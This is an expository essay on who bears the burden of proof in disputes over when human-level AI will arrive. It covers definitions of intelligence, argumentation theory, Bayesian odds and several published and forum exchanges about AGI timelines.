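# The burden of proof in disputes over strong AI: assessing claims about near-term machine intelligence without a theory of intelligence

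## What the dispute is about and what a burden of proof is

Researchers, philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether and when machines will match human intelligence. Some think human-level artificial intelligence is a few years away, and others think it is many decades away. Still others think no computer could ever reach human level, or that current systems already have. Human-level AI means a system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can do, and most authors use artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean nearly the same thing. No theory of intelligence is accepted widely enough to settle the question, so people on every side argue from indirect evidence, such as past forecasts, test scores, and comparisons with other technologies or with animals. They also argue about the burden of proof, which is who must supply evidence for a claim, and how much,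 before anyone should accept it.

### Four claims and two senses of "strong AI"

People in this dispute often conflate four claims: that human-level AI is possible, that it is near, that it is distant, and that it is already here.

The claim that human-level AI is possible does not specify a date. Someone can accept that a machine could in principle do everything a person does and still not expect one before the year 2300. The claim that it is near needs a time horizon, because one person may mean five years and another forty. The claim that it is distant is the most ambiguous of the four, because people use it to mean either "it will come, but late" or "it will not come soon", and the second meaning includes the view that it will never come. The claim that it has arrived depends largely on what the speaker counts as human-level, so two people can agree about every test result and still disagree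 about the claim.

An argument that establishes one of these claims may therefore give little support to another. Suppose an observer assigns a 30% probability to strong AI arriving within twenty years, 50% to it arriving later and 20% to it never arriving, the last only because she suspects that it is impossible. A sound proof that it is possible would reduce the 20% to zero. If the proof gave her no reason to favour one date over another, her probability for the next twenty years would rise to 37.5% and for later arrival to 62.5%, so she would accept the proof and still think that strong AI will probably not arrive within twenty years.

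The term "strong AI" is another source of confusion. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other cognitive states, and that its program thereby explains human cognition. He used "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand back in response to which others. He matches the symbols by shape alone. The people outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer running the program would do,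 so Searle concluded that running the program is not enough for understanding. One objection is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still understand no Chinese.

Philosophers still dispute that answer, but whether it succeeds makes no difference to forecasts of what machines will be able to do, because Searle's argument assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Searle also accepted that machines can think, since he counted the brain as one, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers could have a mind. He denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. In the other sense of the phrase, strong AI is AI that matches human intelligence in all areas, whatever goes on inside it, and this is the sense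 that matters for forecasts of when it will arrive. A system could be strong AI in this sense but not in Searle's, so the Chinese room gives no reason to expect a long wait.

Even the capability sense leaves room for disagreement. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the term AGI assume they share a goal although they define the term differently. OpenAI's well-known definition requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, so whether a system qualifies depends on what an economy pays for. By the paper's count, "generality" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, whether developers could train it for any task, and how well it performs on new data. The paper finds the same kind of disagreement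 around "human-level AI" and "strong AI", and attributes much of it to differences in values, which more data would not remove. No one could prove a claim about when AGI will arrive unless the claim includes a definition. But not every dispute over timing is about definitions, since two people who adopt the same one can still disagree by thirty years about when it will be met.

### What a theory of intelligence would supply

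We can predict when a pot of water will boil if we know its temperature, its boiling point, and how fast it is heating. An accepted theory of intelligence would similarly have to provide a measurable quantity, the value of that quantity at which a system counts as human-level, and a way to tell how far a present system falls short and how fast the gap is closing. The two best-known formal proposals are serious work, but neither comes close to supplying all three.

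The computer scientists Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, started from the complaint that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". Their longer treatment, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), takes an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E.

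Here π is the agent, anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment μ receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in E.

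The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the sort of puzzle found in intelligence tests. The expected number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Simple environments get the most weight so that, on average, an agent gains by preferring simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a motive for the mathematics. This objection is fundamental because the weights determine how agents rank, so choosing different weights produces a different measure.

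No algorithm can compute Υ, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Finding that program would require checking every shorter one, but some programs run forever, and no general procedure can tell which of those still running will eventually stop. Any program that produces the description gives an upper limit on K, but we cannot in general rule out a shorter one. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this, but distinguish a definition from a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and that definition is sound even though no finite set of tests can certify that a sequence has none. This is a fair defence of the definition of Υ, but it does not help anyone estimate how far off human-level AI is.

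The threshold is missing too, because nobody can mark the human level on Legg and Hutter's scale. The theoretical top of the scale is AIXI, an ideal agent that cannot be computed. Near the bottom, Legg and Hutter can rank some very simple agents: one that acts at random scores lowest, one that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded scores higher, and one with a longer memory scores higher still. Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, ranks below the simple table-keeper because it can only play chess. For more complex agents, they note, it is usually hard to establish which of two is more intelligent. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they leave open the possibility that a human's score is not much higher than that of some learning algorithms.

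The AI researcher Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, begins from a different worry. A developer can "buy" high skill at almost any single task by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice, so skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. For each task the contribution has roughly this shape:

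skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty measures how far the solution a task finally requires departs from the simplest solution that works in training. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right.

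The full definition multiplies each task's contribution by the value placed on skill at that task, weights the possible courses of training by their probability, and averages over all the tasks in the chosen range. Suppose two systems start with the same priors, 0.2, and reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.8. The ratio is 1.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent with respect to that task, although an examiner who saw only their final scores could not tell them apart.

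Chollet's definition comes closer to what people mean when they complain that a system has merely memorised its answers, but it can't be computed exactly either. It defines priors, experience and difficulty using algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute exactly. Chollet also describes two other inputs as subjective. One is the level of skill at which a task counts as solved, and the other is the value attached to each task, which sets the frame of reference for the whole definition. Legg and Hutter wanted a single absolute scale for every possible agent, but Chollet holds that a human frame of reference is necessary and that only human-relevant tasks can be meaningfully assessed at present. The two leading proposals therefore disagree about what kind of scale intelligence should have.

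Chollet said explicitly that he wanted a definition useful to researchers, not the "one true" definition or one meant to win broad consensus. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the sprawling everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet's practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows how hard it can be to tell whether a high score means that a system meets the definition. A solver sees a few examples of a transformation applied to coloured grids and must apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that recent models have come close to the maximum score on the first version of ARC, and examines whether those scores reflect the robust competence that the test was meant to measure. Without a settled theory of intelligence, researchers need a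 separate investigation to find out what a near-perfect score implies.

### What a burden of proof is

Without a measure, a person can examine all the available evidence and remain unsure, and who "wins" then depends on what the parties conclude from that uncertainty. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, observe that the burden of proof is a controversial idea with no agreed theory, but that it has a fairly clear function, which is to produce a single outcome when the arguments alone would leave the question open. In their example, a patient who has been harmed sues a doctor. The doctor escapes liability if she shows that she was not negligent, which she can do by showing that she followed the medical guidelines. The evidence about whether she followed them is evenly balanced. Because the law in this example places the burden on the doctor, she loses. If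 the burden were on the patient, the doctor would escape liability on the same evidence.

Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988) defines a burden of proof as an allocation, made within a reasoned dialogue, that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. Much later work draws on this definition. The burden is a matter of degree. Walton allows that it may sometimes be nil, when everyone already accepts the proposition, or tiny, when the arguments on each side balance and a small addition tips them. He lists four things that influence the burden from outside the exchange: the theses the parties have undertaken to prove, the rules of the dialogue, the initial plausibility of each thesis, and special presumptions, such as those made for safety. For example, a person who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded does well to presume that it is.

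Walton also distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. In a dispute, each side defends the negation of the other's thesis, so both have a burden of proof. In what he calls a weakly opposed difference of opinion, one side defends a thesis and the other only doubts it, so the whole burden falls on the first. A sceptic who says "you have not shown that human-level AI will arrive by 2035" is only expressing doubt, but one who says "human-level AI will not arrive before 2100" has advanced a thesis and must argue for it. In arguments about AI, sceptics often move from the first claim to the second without noticing that they have taken on a burden of proof, and their opponents likewise move from "you cannot rule it out" to "it is coming".

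Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, also distinguish between evidential and prudential burdens. An evidential burden depends only on how plausible a claim is given shared background knowledge, and it applies when accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one would be about equally bad. A prudential burden applies when one mistake would be worse than the other. Designers of smoke alarms accept many false alarms because a missed fire is much worse, while criminal courts demand strong proof of guilt because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. The same question can involve either burden. Whether a food additive is harmful is an evidential matter for a chemist who only wants the right answer and a prudential one for a health authority. Similarly, whether human-level AI will arrive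 within ten years is an evidential matter for a curious observer and a prudential one for a government deciding whether to prepare. How far the consequences of a mistake should move the government's threshold is a separate problem. Plausibility still matters under a prudential burden. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of the fear that mobile phones cause cancer. Anyone who considers only how bad cancer is, and ignores how unlikely it is that such weak radiation causes it, will end up paralysed by precaution.

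Pigliucci and Boudry credit the distinction between global and local burdens of proof to Henry Prakken and his colleagues, and Walton also draws it. The global burden applies to what a party ultimately wants to establish and stays with that party throughout the discussion. Local burdens apply to particular steps in the argument and can pass back and forth between the parties. In a trial, the prosecution has to establish guilt throughout, but a lawyer who calls a witness biased has to give some reason for saying so. Someone who argues that human-level AI is near has a global burden to establish that conclusion. If she cites a test score, she takes on a local burden to show that the test measures the ability in question. If her critic replies that the answers had leaked into the system's training data, he takes on a local burden to show that they had, but his failure to do so would not establish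 her conclusion.

Pigliucci and Boudry give two reasons to reject the popular rule that the burden of proof always falls on whoever makes the "positive" claim. First, any positive claim can be reworded as a negative one, because to assert that something of a certain kind exists is to deny that everything is of some other kind. Second, the burden sometimes plainly rests on the denier. Historians no longer have to prove afresh that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in the concentration camps; anyone who denies it has to prove their case. In disputes about AI, the rule can put the burden on opposite sides depending on how the same disagreement is phrased. "Human-level AI will arrive within twenty years" sounds positive, so the burden seems to fall on the optimist. But if the question is whether there is a barrier, meaning anything that would prevent human-level AI or delay it for a long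 time, the sceptic makes the positive claim and the burden seems to fall on the sceptic.

Pigliucci and Boudry argue that the evidential burden depends only on a claim's prior plausibility, not on its grammar. Believers in alien visits carry the burden because such visits are very improbable given what physicists and engineers know about interstellar travel.

### Does a discussion about belief need a threshold?

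All of this assumes that a party can at some point have proved enough. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford questioned that assumption in 2007, charging theorists of argument with a "hasty transference" of a legal idea to ordinary discussion. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) recounts their objection and tries to answer it. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a standard such as proof beyond reasonable doubt and a rule for what happens when the evidence falls short. Many discussions don't end in a decision. Their purpose is to make people more or less confident of something, so an argument that moves a listener from 20% to 35% confidence succeeds whether or not 35% meets a standard of proof.

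*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* replies that legal and everyday argument share a structure, using an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B opposes it. M will invest only if persuaded that the property is profitable. If M stays in doubt, M keeps the money and B wins without having to argue. The burden of proof is A's risk of failing to persuade M, and it arises in markets and homes as much as in courtrooms.

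The example works because M has to decide what to do with the money. If M were only wondering how profitable the property might be, staying in doubt would not count as a victory for anyone. Hahn and Oaksford's objection therefore holds for the part of the AI dispute that concerns only what to believe, but it is much weaker when an investor, a ministry or a laboratory has to act. Aijaz and colleagues offer a partial way to reconcile the two positions. They distinguish a burden on one's attitude to a proposition from a dialectical burden, which is a requirement to provide supporting arguments as part of a deliberation. They argue that uneven burdens on attitudes make sense only when weighing the support for a proposition serves some further end, such as action or persuasion. Uneven dialectical burdens can be useful even when truth is the sole aim. For example, it may help an inquiry to ask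 the person with the surprising forecast to give her reasons first, without anyone treating the forecast as false in the meantime.

### The size of a burden

Probability theory makes it possible to say how large a burden is. The convenient tool is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and 50% to even odds. The rule states:

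odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two people ask whether human-level AI will arrive within some agreed period. One starts at 10% and the other at 40%, and each will call the claim more likely than not once its probability passes 50%. The first starts from odds of 1 to 9 and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 9. The second starts from odds of 2 to 3 and needs a ratio above only 1.5. The size of the burden is the likelihood ratio required, which depends on the starting probability and the threshold.

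| Starting probability | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 75% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 891 |
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Hahn and Oaksford's point still holds in this form. A person with no threshold can ignore the columns and still use the rule. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 takes the first observer from 10% to 25% and the second from 40% to about 67%, and both have learned the same amount. Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, that scored its speakers in a similar way. The audience voted before and after, and the side that had gained the most votes won, even if most of the audience still disagreed with it. A speaker can win under this scoring even if her thesis remains improbable.

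An observation that is just as probable whether human-level AI is near or far has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not help meet a burden of proof and should not change anyone's estimate, however relevant or striking it seems. Small pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Two independent findings with a ratio of 3 each meet a burden of 9, but two reports of the same test result are still one finding. The same arithmetic applies to the sceptic. Lowering the second observer's estimate from 40% to 10% takes evidence six times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true, and merely asking the other side for proof does not supply that evidence.

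Much of the dispute over who must prove what is thus about the starting probability. Pigliucci and Boudry saw that this could make the burden arbitrary, since any enthusiast could declare a high prior and shift the burden to someone else. They ask that priors rest on common background knowledge and, since objective figures are seldom available, on agreement among the relevant experts. They suggest in a footnote that where the experts have no view, the burden arguably falls on whoever makes "a new or interesting claim". Background knowledge and expert agreement give a clear answer about alien spacecraft. But experts disagree about what human-level AI means and when to expect it. The footnote offers little help, since a forecast that it will arrive within five years and a claim to have discovered a permanent barrier would both be new and interesting.

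## Who has been said to bear the burden

Neither shared background knowledge nor expert agreement settles a starting probability for human-level AI, so people have argued about who has to supply the evidence. Some place the burden on anyone who says human-level AI is near, others on anyone who says it is distant, and others on anyone who gives a confident date, whether near or distant. All of them mean the evidential burden, not the prudential one.

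### Those who say it is near

People usually place the burden on the optimist on the grounds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule supports this maxim, but we still need a way to tell which claims are extraordinary. Someone who rejects a forecast because nobody has proved it is relying on the low probability she gave it to begin with, and it is fair to ask why she set it low.

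The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) places the burden on defenders of the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that these defenders, who include leading philosophers and AI researchers, rely on assumptions about growth that they have not adequately supported. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a short online account of the paper, explains that the hypothesis requires intelligence to grow at least exponentially for a prolonged period. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs many excellent reasons, and he thinks we should have very little confidence in it until someone supplies them. He also gives reasons to doubt that growth would be so fast, including that good ideas become harder to find.

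Thorstad questions whether AI will rapidly improve itself, not whether it will reach human level. A person could expect human-level AI in 2030 and slow progress afterwards, or no human-level AI until 2100 and then an intelligence explosion. His argument therefore counts against a forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon only if that forecast depends on AI improving itself. Some forecasts do, because the forecasters expect AI systems to take over much of AI research within a few years.

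In October 2025, in an essay on a web forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, a sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. The sceptic compared this to the chance that Jill Stein, a minor-party candidate, would win the US presidency in 2028. The estimate uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must think, plan, learn and solve problems just as humans do, and be at least as data-efficient as a person, needing no more examples to learn the same thing. The sceptic called this the only kind of system that could plausibly automate all human labour. One reader replied that the bar was too high, because software that is much faster and cheaper than a person could do the same work while learning less efficiently. Someone could accept the sceptic's figure for the demanding definition and still give a 30% chance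 to a system that does most paid work as well as people do.

The sceptic's main argument is that AGI within seven years would require several unlikely events. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cope badly with problems unlike their training examples, and the sceptic saw no prospect that making them larger would fix this. AGI would therefore need a new approach, which someone would have to discover and others would have to develop into a working system.

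Each added requirement lowers the probability, but 0.1% is very low. To reach 0.1%, someone who started at 10% would need evidence 111 times more probable if AGI will not arrive within seven years than if it will. The failings of language models in 2025 are not evidence of that strength, because the systems of 2025 would probably have had obvious failings even if AGI were going to arrive in 2031.

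### Those who say it is distant

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that what counts as a bold claim about AI has changed within a decade. She recalls that people once needed strong evidence to argue that anything like human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century. Her example is an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. At the time, one side said that the technology might be only a couple of decades away, so people should prepare, and the other said that it was not, so preparing would be a waste of time. Toner considers this a perfectly sensible debate, whoever was right.

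Today's long forecasts are much shorter than they used to be. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI. He is at the cautious end of the current debate, yet his median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

This change in opinion suggests a reason to shift the burden of proof. Someone who gives human-level AI almost no chance before 2050 now disagrees even with people known for expecting a long wait, and should be able to explain what they have missed. But opinion can also change because of fashion, so the strength of the argument depends on the evidence that changed people's minds.

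One writer offered such evidence in 2026 and said explicitly that the burden of proof falls on those who predict very long timelines. The writer argued that AI companies' revenue has grown so fast that very long timelines would require the growth to slow dramatically, and that customers who pay for a product every day are less likely to be mistaken about its value than investors who bet on its future. A critic replied that growth has to slow dramatically whether or not human-level AI is near, so predicting a slowdown carries no special burden. The annualised revenue of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, a factor of 300. Six more years of growth at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, while the whole world currently produces about $111 trillion a year.

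A defender of the revenue argument replied that it does not require growth to continue forever. If AI earned $10 trillion a year and was still improving quickly, that would be a strong sign of AGI, and each year of rapid growth makes that level more likely. This is a fair point, and fast growth is somewhat more probable if human-level AI is near than if it is far off. But useful software well short of human-level AI can also earn a great deal of money, so the likelihood ratio is too modest to put the whole burden on anyone who expects a long wait.

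### How the burden moved in one exchange

The sceptic's October 2025 essay led to a long argument with a critic who also doubted that language models would become AGI. They disagreed about one sentence, in which the sceptic claimed without giving a reason that even if someone discovered the right new approach soon, it was "extremely unlikely" to become a working AGI within seven years.

The critic argued from the history of language models that the sceptic should be much less certain about how long a new approach would take. In 2018 the language-model approach amounted to little more than a research paper or two. Within seven years it had led to systems that could pass PhD qualifying exams and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have sounded absurd as a prediction in 2018.

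The sceptic replied with a dilemma. If language models do lead to AGI, seven years had already passed without producing it. If they do not, their history shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that enough can happen to produce AGI. Both points are correct, but they shifted the burden of proof to the critic. The sceptic had claimed that seven years was extremely unlikely to be enough, and now faulted the critic for not showing that it would be.

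The critic separated two claims. The strong claim is that the chance of getting from obscure papers to AGI in as little as seven years is extremely low, say under 10%. The weak claim is that the chance is not overwhelmingly high, say under 90%. The critic accepted the weak claim but pointed out that the essay's argument depended on the strong one, which the sceptic had not defended.

The sceptic denied having retreated and asked the critic to set out the argument from the history of language models step by step, which returned the burden of proof to the critic. The sceptic also borrowed a point from the physicist David Deutsch, that predicting the content of future science is as hard as discovering it. But as the critic objected, this point undermines the sceptic's own claim, because if nobody can know how long a new approach will take, nobody can know that it will take more than seven years.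 The critic proposed starting at around 50%, since some developments in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

The sceptic then agreed that the complaint was reasonable, admitted that the estimate rested on intuition, and began to give evidence. The sceptic dated backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to 1970. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that showed how powerful the method could be, followed 42 years later, in 2012. The sceptic later added that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, expected his own plan for reaching human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much more. The critic answered that the right idea might already have been in obscure papers for years, in which case only the remaining time matters.

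These are the right things to argue about, but they don't support a confident figure on either side. One approach made remarkable progress in seven years, while another took four decades to show its capabilities. The critic said that a figure under 20% would have been close enough to need no reply, and objected only to one as extreme as 0.1%. The sceptic pointed out that the 0.1% was for AGI within seven years by any route, and that the essay gave no number for this particular step. The two had exchanged many long messages before finding that they might not disagree by much.

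### Those who give a confident date

A third position places the burden on anyone who makes a confident forecast, whether early or late. Forethought quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that AI systems will amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Suppose someone else says that human-level AI will almost certainly not arrive before 2050. Both forecasts imply that human-level AI is very unlikely to arrive between 2030 and 2050, so each forecaster needs a reason to rule out those twenty years. A person who spreads her probability over many decades does not need such a reason.

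Tsvi defended a version of this position in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram, who shares his worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Abram had put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 60%, and Tsvi asked where this confidence came from. He argued that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which a computer does not contain by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge. He saw no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of these ideas. He concluded that we should be fairly uncertain about when they will find the rest, and should therefore spread our probability over a long period, with some tilt towards earlier dates.

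Abram answered that the same reasoning would show that bridges are a long way off, because it leaves out the people trying to build them. He also compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. If the water has risen exponentially from less than an inch to several feet, it is reasonable to worry that it will soon overflow, even if a companion insists the dam is very high. Abram admitted that the analogy is imperfect because people also disagree about the water level. This is a serious weakness, since without an accepted measure of intelligence nobody can measure either the water level or the height of the dam.

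Abram then asked Tsvi to justify his own confidence. Tsvi put the chance that the kind of work AI companies were doing would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%. His reason was that most people never have an idea of the kind he thinks is missing, and a lucky few have one in a lifetime. Abram asked why the missing ideas should be so different from the improvements AI researchers were already making. The question was fair, because a forecast of under 4% is also confident.

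Spreading probability widely does not settle whether Abram or Tsvi was closer, because there is more than one way to spread it. Suppose two people know only that AGI will take between one and a hundred years. One treats every year as equally likely and gets about a 4% chance that it will arrive within five years. The other treats every doubling of the wait as equally likely, so that "two to four years" has the same probability as "twenty to forty", and gets about 35%. The second figure is almost nine times the first, though both people have the same information. A wide spread is a weaker claim than a confident date, but it is still a claim. Abram's 60% is higher than both figures, so he needs positive evidence whichever starting point he accepts. Tsvi's figure is close to the lower one, but he would need evidence to persuade someone who started from the higher.

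The prediction that strong AI will not arrive this year has been right every year so far. Sceptics may argue from this record that the burden of proof should stay on those who expect a change, but the record supports only a claim about single years. The table shows how a constant yearly chance adds up over time.

| Chance each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
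|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 53% | 78% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 93% | 99% |

If human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, a person who says "not this year" will be right 97% of the time, but she will more likely than not be wrong if she says "not in the next 25 years". The fact that it hasn't arrived yet is some evidence that the yearly chance has been low. But the record would look the same today whether human-level AI was going to arrive next year or in 2100, so we can't use it to decide between those dates.

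Another objection is that an event is more likely to fall in a longer period than in a shorter one. "By 2030" covers only a few years, while "after 2030 or never" covers all the rest of time, so without special information the second is more likely. This is correct, and it gives a lighter burden to someone who merely doubts that human-level AI will arrive by 2030. But the same reasoning counts against someone who says "not before 2050", because she is ruling out more than twenty years. To be 95% confident that human-level AI won't arrive for 25 years, she has to put the average chance at about 0.2% a year. A 60% chance within five years requires about 17% a year. The forum sceptic's 0.1% over seven years is about one in 7,000 each year. All three figures need a defence because they are far from what a person with no evidence about timing would choose.

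The yearly chance of AGI need not stay constant. Tsvi asked why Abram expected it to drop if AGI had not arrived within about five years, rather than stay the same from year to year. Abram replied that recent progress depended on exponentially growing investment in computing, which could not continue past about 2030 without something extreme happening. If AGI had not arrived by then, he argued, progress would slow, and the failure would also be some evidence that the current approach does not work. This is a good reason to expect the chance to fall after 2030, but it does not show that AGI is more likely than not to arrive before then, which was the claim Tsvi had asked him to defend.

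### The same quarrel over present systems

People who disagree about whether human-level AI is already here also argue about the burden of proof, often by asking whether language models think at all. Critics say a language model is "just a next-token predictor", meaning it was trained only to guess the next word or part of a word in a text. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) reply that this description does not show that the model lacks cognition, and that critics who use it often fail to name the ability they think is missing.

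Hussain and colleagues argue mainly by comparison with evolution. Natural selection favours creatures that leave descendants, so by the critics' reasoning humans are "just next-child producers" and do not think either. A system may develop complicated abilities in order to meet a simple training goal. For example, a model that learned what human writers were trying to achieve could predict their text better. Hussain and colleagues also point out that describing language models as next-token predictors is out of date, since developers now train most of them further with human feedback and with rewards for correct answers, although next-token prediction still takes up most of the data and computing power. They allow that evolution may have shaped humans in a richer environment than any collection of text. The comparison therefore shows that the critics' inference is invalid, but not that their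 conclusion is false.

A more moderate critic accepts that a machine could think but wants the burden of evidence to be very high, because people readily see thought in even the simplest machines. Hussain and colleagues agree that this is a danger, but they say people also tend to regard human thought as so special that nothing else could share it. Researchers resisted the idea that animals have emotions or self-awareness, and came to find it useful only as evidence accumulated. Because the two biases push in opposite directions, neither is enough on its own to justify a special burden. Hussain and colleagues propose that researchers state which form of cognition they mean and what would count as evidence for it, and apply the same standards to humans and machines.

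Some have argued that a critic who asserts that a next-token predictor cannot think has to explain which ability it lacks, and why being trained to predict text would prevent it from having that ability. They do not argue that language models think, so a critic who only doubts it can accept their whole argument.

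## The argument that no barrier is known

Many people expect human-level AI because they know of nothing that would stop it. The brain is a physical object, evolution produced it without foresight, and nobody has found a law of nature that would keep engineers from building something equally capable. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) put this reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. His larger aim was to show that machines will become far more intelligent than people. As a first step, he claimed that there will be human-level AI, which he defined as AI at least as intelligent as an average human, "before long, absent defeaters".

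### The emulation argument and the evolution argument

The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws, and he points out that every organ of the body appears to be one. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He supports the second premise by claiming that a simulation can come as close as we like to any physical process, and by citing our steadily growing ability to simulate biological systems. The third premise is nearly true by definition because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which also lets him set aside Searle's Chinese room.

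Some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that no computer could match the brain. Chalmers rejects their arguments, but he also notes that his own argument does not require the AI to be a conventional computer. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers might still build a device that uses the same processes. Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that something nonphysical, which nobody could emulate, helps control the brain. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

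The evolution argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If it did, then we can produce AI before long.

One argument holds that people should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they have intelligence and foresight and evolution has neither. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that evolution lacks both, but it is much harder to defend the claim that having them would let people do the job much faster.

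### What "before long" and "absent defeaters" mean

Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries. He chose this period to make his prediction conservative, since advocates of the singularity usually spoke of decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of seeing it before 2100 at more than one half. He thought the main bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

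Chalmers's answers to critics depend on the long time frame. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex for us to emulate before long. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that he expected us to be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for any remaining structure that matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third, ending in about 2300, for embodiment and interaction with the environment. He called these deliberately generous figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates", but someone could accept them all and still think that human-level AI is more than 200 years away.

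The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that existing systems were very far from human level. Chalmers replied that this distance may cast doubt on forecasts of years, and perhaps of decades, but casts little on a forecast of centuries. The reply is sound, but in making it Chalmers concedes that his argument does not defend a short forecast. The philosopher Prinz (2013) similarly argued that, on a time frame of centuries, superintelligence will not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive unless we learn to extend life dramatically. Someone who is certain that human-level AI will arrive within 300 years, and has no reason to favour any year over another, would give it about a 3% chance of arriving in the next ten.

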